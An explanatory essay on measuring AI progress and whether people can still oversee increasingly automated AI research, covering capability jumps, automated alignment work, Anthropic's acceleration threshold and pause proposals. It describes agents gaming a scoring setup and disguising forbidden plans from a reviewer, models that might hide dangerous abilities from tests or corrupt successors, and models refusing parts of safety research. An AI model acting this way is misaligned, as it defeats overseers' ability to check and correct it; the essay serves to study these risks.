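Ord points out that the same progress can look linear or exponential. A chess program that gains 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale improves in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every eight years, because every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Ord argues that it is unclear which description suits chess better, and that general measures of AI have the same problem.

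Some measures can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An agent that makes an error on 10 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row without an error. With errors on 1 per cent of steps, it can manage 69, and with errors on 0.1 per cent, 693. If it stopped making errors, the number of steps would have no limit, although its reliability would only have risen from 99.9 to 100 per cent.

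METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, however long. It could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole in 1916, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

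Some results stay the same when we change the scale. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so Ord's test for singular growth gives the same answer for both. The size of a jump in years also stays the same if we convert both the old trend and the new result. For example, a chess program that is three years ahead of the trend in Elo points is still three years ahead if we convert Elo points to odds of winning.

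Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on the curve used to project past progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if we expect ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But warships of the period had been growing faster than that, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI progress is already accelerating, a straight line through the old data will make later models look like jumps.

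### Jumps that only outsiders see

If a laboratory holds back its models, steady progress can look like a jump to everyone outside it, and even a delay of a few weeks matters when progress is fast. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and had concluded by September 23 that it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The public could not read this conclusion until November 9, 47 days later. Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on the company's internal index, which amounts to nearly 4 points over 47 days. At the earlier, slower pace, that gain would have taken three months.

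Outsiders may also underestimate a model they can use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that companies run their models with far more computing power than ordinary customers can afford, so the same model can do more inside the company.

### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, looked like a jump at first, but the evidence was uncertain. In LessWrong's discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter called the model "a huge discontinuous jump". An estimate based on its score of 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified implied that time horizons had grown 5.7-fold in 61 days, doubling every 24 days. The commenter acknowledged that the error bars were wide, and near the top of a test, a small change in the score produces a very large change in the estimated horizon.

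Anthropic's version of the ECI gives a more modest result. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for earlier models, which rose 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of that trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the apparent speed-up depends on where the faster trend begins. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if that trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, because the new slope then depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

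The score is also less certain than those of earlier models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and other reasonable selections of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. Even in computer security, where the model caused the most alarm, its results on some tests were not unusual. *How good is Mythos?* reports that the model scored almost exactly on the trend line on Microsoft's test of security skills. On CyberGym, another security test, it scored 83.1 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8.

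Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. That fits the suggestion that Mythos Preview owed part of its ability to its size. Anthropic credited the advances to research by its staff, done without much help from AI. If this was a jump, self-improvement doesn't seem to have caused it.

The internal models in METR's November graph rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but not a jump combined with faster progress. A LessWrong user redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data well.

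The two accounts are hard to tell apart after only one year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, progress at 1.9 times that pace adds 28.5 points in a year. A jump of 4 points followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace adds almost exactly the same. The totals diverge in the second year, when the first path adds another 28.5 points and the second adds about 24.5. dprkay also notes that the measurement errors are large and that METR wasn't allowed to publish most of the relevant data.

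### What would count as a real jump

A year of progress in one step would be a reasonable threshold for AI. On the ECI that is about 15 points, more than twice what Mythos Preview gained on its trend and too much to put down to ordinary variation between models. It would be good evidence of a real discontinuity if:

- the step also appeared on measures without a ceiling, such as errors per step or the cost of completing a fixed task
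- it remained when researchers fitted an accelerating curve to the earlier models instead of a straight line
- it remained when they plotted every internal model by the date it finished training
- the new model clearly beat older ones that had used the same amount of training compute, so that higher spending couldn't explain the gain.

Outsiders can check the first two if the model is public. To check the others, they need laboratories to disclose training dates, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, or to let an independent evaluator examine this information and publish the results. Showing that self-improvement caused the jump would also require a record of which discoveries went into the model and how much of the work behind them AI did.

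## Whether people could still understand and oversee the systems

People can lose their understanding of AI systems, their control over them, or both, even if there is no sudden leap and every new model is exactly on trend. Control here means being able to check a system and stop it in time.

### Losing comprehension and losing control

Suppose an agent tries a thousand changes to the code that trains a model, keeps the 30 that raise a test score, and starts again from the result. After ten rounds the code contains 300 changes. Each one raised the score, so the laboratory has good reason to think it works. But perhaps nobody can explain why the changes work together, or predict which of them would fail in a larger model. Anthropic quotes an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

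Ignorance of this kind isn't always dangerous. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, but they could see what it did and stop giving it.

People can lose control of even a simple system. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because faulty software sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. Engineers could explain the fault afterwards, but they didn't find it quickly enough to prevent the losses. AI companies also have control problems, even at today's pace of development. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which leading models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most caused no known real-world harm.

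### What a jump would add

A laboratory can use a model it has already examined to help check or correct the next one, which should work best when the two are close in ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 correct bad behaviour in an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

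That is encouraging, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. A jump equal to a full year of progress would make the gap more than seven times as wide, and nobody has shown that the method works across a gap that large.

A jump would also leave people without intermediate models to learn from. Suppose a model tries to hide a dangerous ability, and each of 20 independent tests has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it. Together, the tests have a 99 per cent chance of catching the model. If later models hide the ability better, so that the chance per test falls to 10, 5 and then 1 per cent, the chance of catching them falls to 88, 64 and 18 per cent. With gradual progress, the laboratory would probably catch some of the earlier models and design better tests before the most deceptive one arrived.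 If that model came straight after the first, it would probably pass the old tests.

AI systems that build their successors can also pass on their flaws. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. Anthropic describes an accidental version, in which the rare misalignment of today's models becomes more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

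Tools for finding flaws in a model can inherit those flaws if they are built from the same model. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to describe, in words, what is going on inside another model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who built oracles from two models with odd fixations, one on Italian food and one on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other oracle's. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word. A laboratory that builds its checking tools from its latest model may therefore miss the flaws it most needs to find, so it should keep some tools built from a different line of models.

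AI systems can still inherit flaws when progress is gradual, because there are more handovers from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a lasting flaw that nobody notices, ten generations have an 18 per cent chance of introducing at least one. One large step involves a single handover, but people would know much less about the resulting system.

### Checking already falls behind

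Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. The company now has a Claude model read each proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

All of those bugs had got past the existing checks, so catching a third is a real improvement, but it doesn't make up for a large increase in code. Suppose a company merges eight times as much code, with as many hidden bugs per line as before. If an automated reviewer removes a third of the bugs, more than five times as many as before still get through. To return to the old total, the number of bugs per line would also have to fall by about four-fifths. Many Anthropic staff rate Claude's code as about equal to human code, which suggests that it hasn't fallen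 that far.

People also increasingly depend on AI to measure how well AI performs. Anthropic, which used a Claude model to judge which sessions succeeded, reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In the autumn of 2026, about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. This is some reassurance that people are still involved, but their attention could be spread thin. If the number of changes rose eightfold and the same staff still had to work on 88 per cent of them, each of those changes would get an eighth as much attention as before. A person may also tell an agent to try again without understanding what it did.

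Outside evaluators are struggling to keep up as well. In June METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, but the tasks weren't hard enough to find one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

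Reviews can also arrive late. Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR published its review on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned about Opus 4.6 since its release, and that kind of evidence is available only after a company has taken the risk.

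### Whether AI can judge safety research

If people can't check everything themselves, they will need AI to help decide which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and then scored them again. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and the researchers were strongly confident in those scores. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

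Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's result is only just within the range that guessing could produce.

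Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 per cent right. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. That may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test didn't provide enough resources for a considered opinion.

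A much larger experiment found a similar weakness in the proposals that models write. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only the research literature available in 2025, then compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. The models chose much the same problems and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, thought that the AI proposals were weakest, compared with the human ideas, in their chances of success. The worst were those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so the models don't seem to have found good directions that people had overlooked.

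Anthropic's test of research decisions is consistent with this. It included moments when a researcher had gone wrong and 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In those 127, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of feedback. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the thinking needed to manage AI risk has no practical test and depends on the kind of argument philosophers use. A model can learn from millions of failed programs, but there is no comparable record of plans for handling superintelligence and how they turned out.

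### Where AI can do the checking

The best reason to think oversight can keep up is that checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. If all AI research were like this, people could oversee systems far cleverer than themselves.

Some alignment research is like this, because benchmarks already measure the behaviour that researchers want to change. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They gave each failure to a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and checked the model's score, then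 repeated the process for up to 48 hours. A method counted only if it didn't significantly lower the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to tests that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a laboratory could afford a lot of this work.

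Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The safeguards were also coarse. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods still passed because the samples were too small to show that the drops were real.

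The experiment also included a low-effort safeguard to help people understand the agents' methods. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A separate Claude model compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that didn't match its description. Laboratories could apply the same rule to most automated research. But the agents wrote 1,601 of these papers, more than anyone is likely to read carefully, and their methods became more complicated over time.

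An automatic monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from an attempt that the monitor had caught. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case and may share the blind spots of the agents, which ran on the same model.

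Agents can reduce only the failures that someone can measure, and new or rare failures have no benchmark. Failures that appear slowly are also harder to reduce, because each attempt takes longer to test. An agent can make at most 96 half-hour training attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appeared only after three days of work, 96 attempts would take more than nine months. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

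A laboratory that relies on AI systems to do research must also know that they aren't undermining it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models for sabotage as they acted as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The team confirmed no cases. Two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research, but refusals are at least easy to see. The tests included models as old as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they provide little reassurance about much stronger ones.

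### What a proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee than any number of tests. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. A computer can check such a proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Such proofs used to take experts years, and those for a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

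One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the programs do anything useful. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program must do, and it is easy to leave something out of a specification. For example, the specification for a sorting program might require only that it always return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, because it doesn't require the program to keep the original items.

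An AI laboratory might use such proofs to show that its training code performs the intended calculation, or that an agent's software can't open a connection to the internet. It couldn't prove that the finished network is honest, because nobody has written an exact specification of honesty. Proofs are therefore more useful for controlling a system than for understanding it, since they can make the barriers around it more reliable even if nobody understands how it works.

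### Anthropic's warning threshold

Companies have tried to decide in advance how much acceleration should trigger stronger precautions. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think it is close to having.

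The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. Several conditions apply:

- The comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
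- Progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.
- Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting such a doubling, without having observed it yet.

The assessments changed quickly during 2026:

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
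| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet it, but is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because Anthropic based its November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on any current model. METR was also more cautious than the table suggests. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July. But Cotra read METR's findings on November 6 as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

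Anthropic's definition allows for expectations because measurements come late. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research on January 1. If the laboratory takes three months to build a model with the new methods, and needs two more models over the next four months to rule out a fluke, it won't be sure of the speedup until August. By then it will have made as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old pace. Anthropic told investors in November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

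A decision based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR couldn't publish the company's forecasts. Still, Anthropic publishes more than it has to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of the company's regular risk reports but now thinks they reveal a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

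Meeting the threshold leads mainly to more monitoring. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

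Other companies define their thresholds differently. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027 at about 30 per cent. These thresholds are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8. Revisions can correct mistakes, but they also make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its commitments.

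A threshold based on the pace of progress also leaves out how quickly people can check the results. A laboratory with fast, reliable reviewers might be safe at twice the old pace, but a long backlog might make a laboratory unsafe even if its research hadn't sped up. Laboratories should therefore also have a threshold for the number of models or major changes in use that no one has finished examining.

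### The warnings of September 2026

Concern about oversight spread well beyond the people who expect a sudden jump. A total of 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking the US government for a way to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

In September Paul Christiano, who had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that leading AI figures supported the warning. Christiano's case shows that someone can expect smooth progress and still fear that people will lose control.

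On September 28, a group that included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on the intelligence explosion. According to Olson, they estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one scenario, a year of progress takes a few weeks. The group asked governments to require incident reports, independent evaluation and safety rules for testing powerful systems, and to create ways of slowing or pausing some AI work.

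If a year of progress took four weeks, a team that needed six weeks to examine a model would finish after a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Its report would describe a system that the laboratory had long since replaced. The paper calls this outcome far from certain, since shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. It argues for preparing early because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. This argument applies even if an explosion is unlikely, as long as one is possible and would be too fast for a response that starts from nothing.

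### Reporting, speed limits and pauses

The mildest proposal is for laboratories to report their generation times. If one laboratory's fell from six months to six weeks, a regulator would know that a two-month review could no longer finish before the next generation arrived.

The main objection is commercial secrecy. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic co-founder also gave this as a reason for redacting METR's study. Secrecy is a reasonable concern when publishing a training method, but a much weaker reason to withhold a date or a duration, especially from a government or evaluator that can keep it confidential. A more practical difficulty is that laboratories also improve their models between full training runs, so a regulator would have to define what counts as a generation.

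Ord lists stronger measures, including limits on how much capability can rise in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A monthly limit would address both a sudden jump and a rapid but smooth rise. For example, a limit of two ECI points a month would allow a rise of 24 points over a year but not a 15-point jump in a single release.

Nobody can measure capability accurately enough to enforce such a limit. METR analysed the same data in different reasonable ways and got results ranging from almost no acceleration at Anthropic to nearly a tripling of the pace. A laboratory could also hold down its official score by improving only the skills that the index doesn't cover. A rule could instead forbid a laboratory from using a new model to build its successor until an independent team had finished examining the new model. Inspectors would then have to check dates and records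 of computer use, which are easier to verify than a score for general intelligence.

A pause would give people the most time. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it won't limit its pace alone. By his reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

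The main objection to a pause is that someone might cheat. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that any laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The trust and inspection methods behind past arms-control agreements took decades to build.

A pause by one company would be much easier to arrange, but Anthropic thinks it would mainly change which company is in front. That is true of a long pause, but a short one could still be useful. A company three months ahead of its rivals could spend those months checking its latest model, giving up its lead without falling behind.

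A badly designed pause could also end in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose laboratories stopped large training runs for a year but kept looking for better methods, and algorithmic efficiency went on tripling each year. The first large model after the pause would include the whole threefold gain. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that is about 7 points, or nearly six months of progress in one step, not counting any chips the laboratory had bought in the meantime. To prevent this, a pause would have to cover research into better algorithms, as Christiano wants, or end with a series of smaller models that people could examine one at a time.
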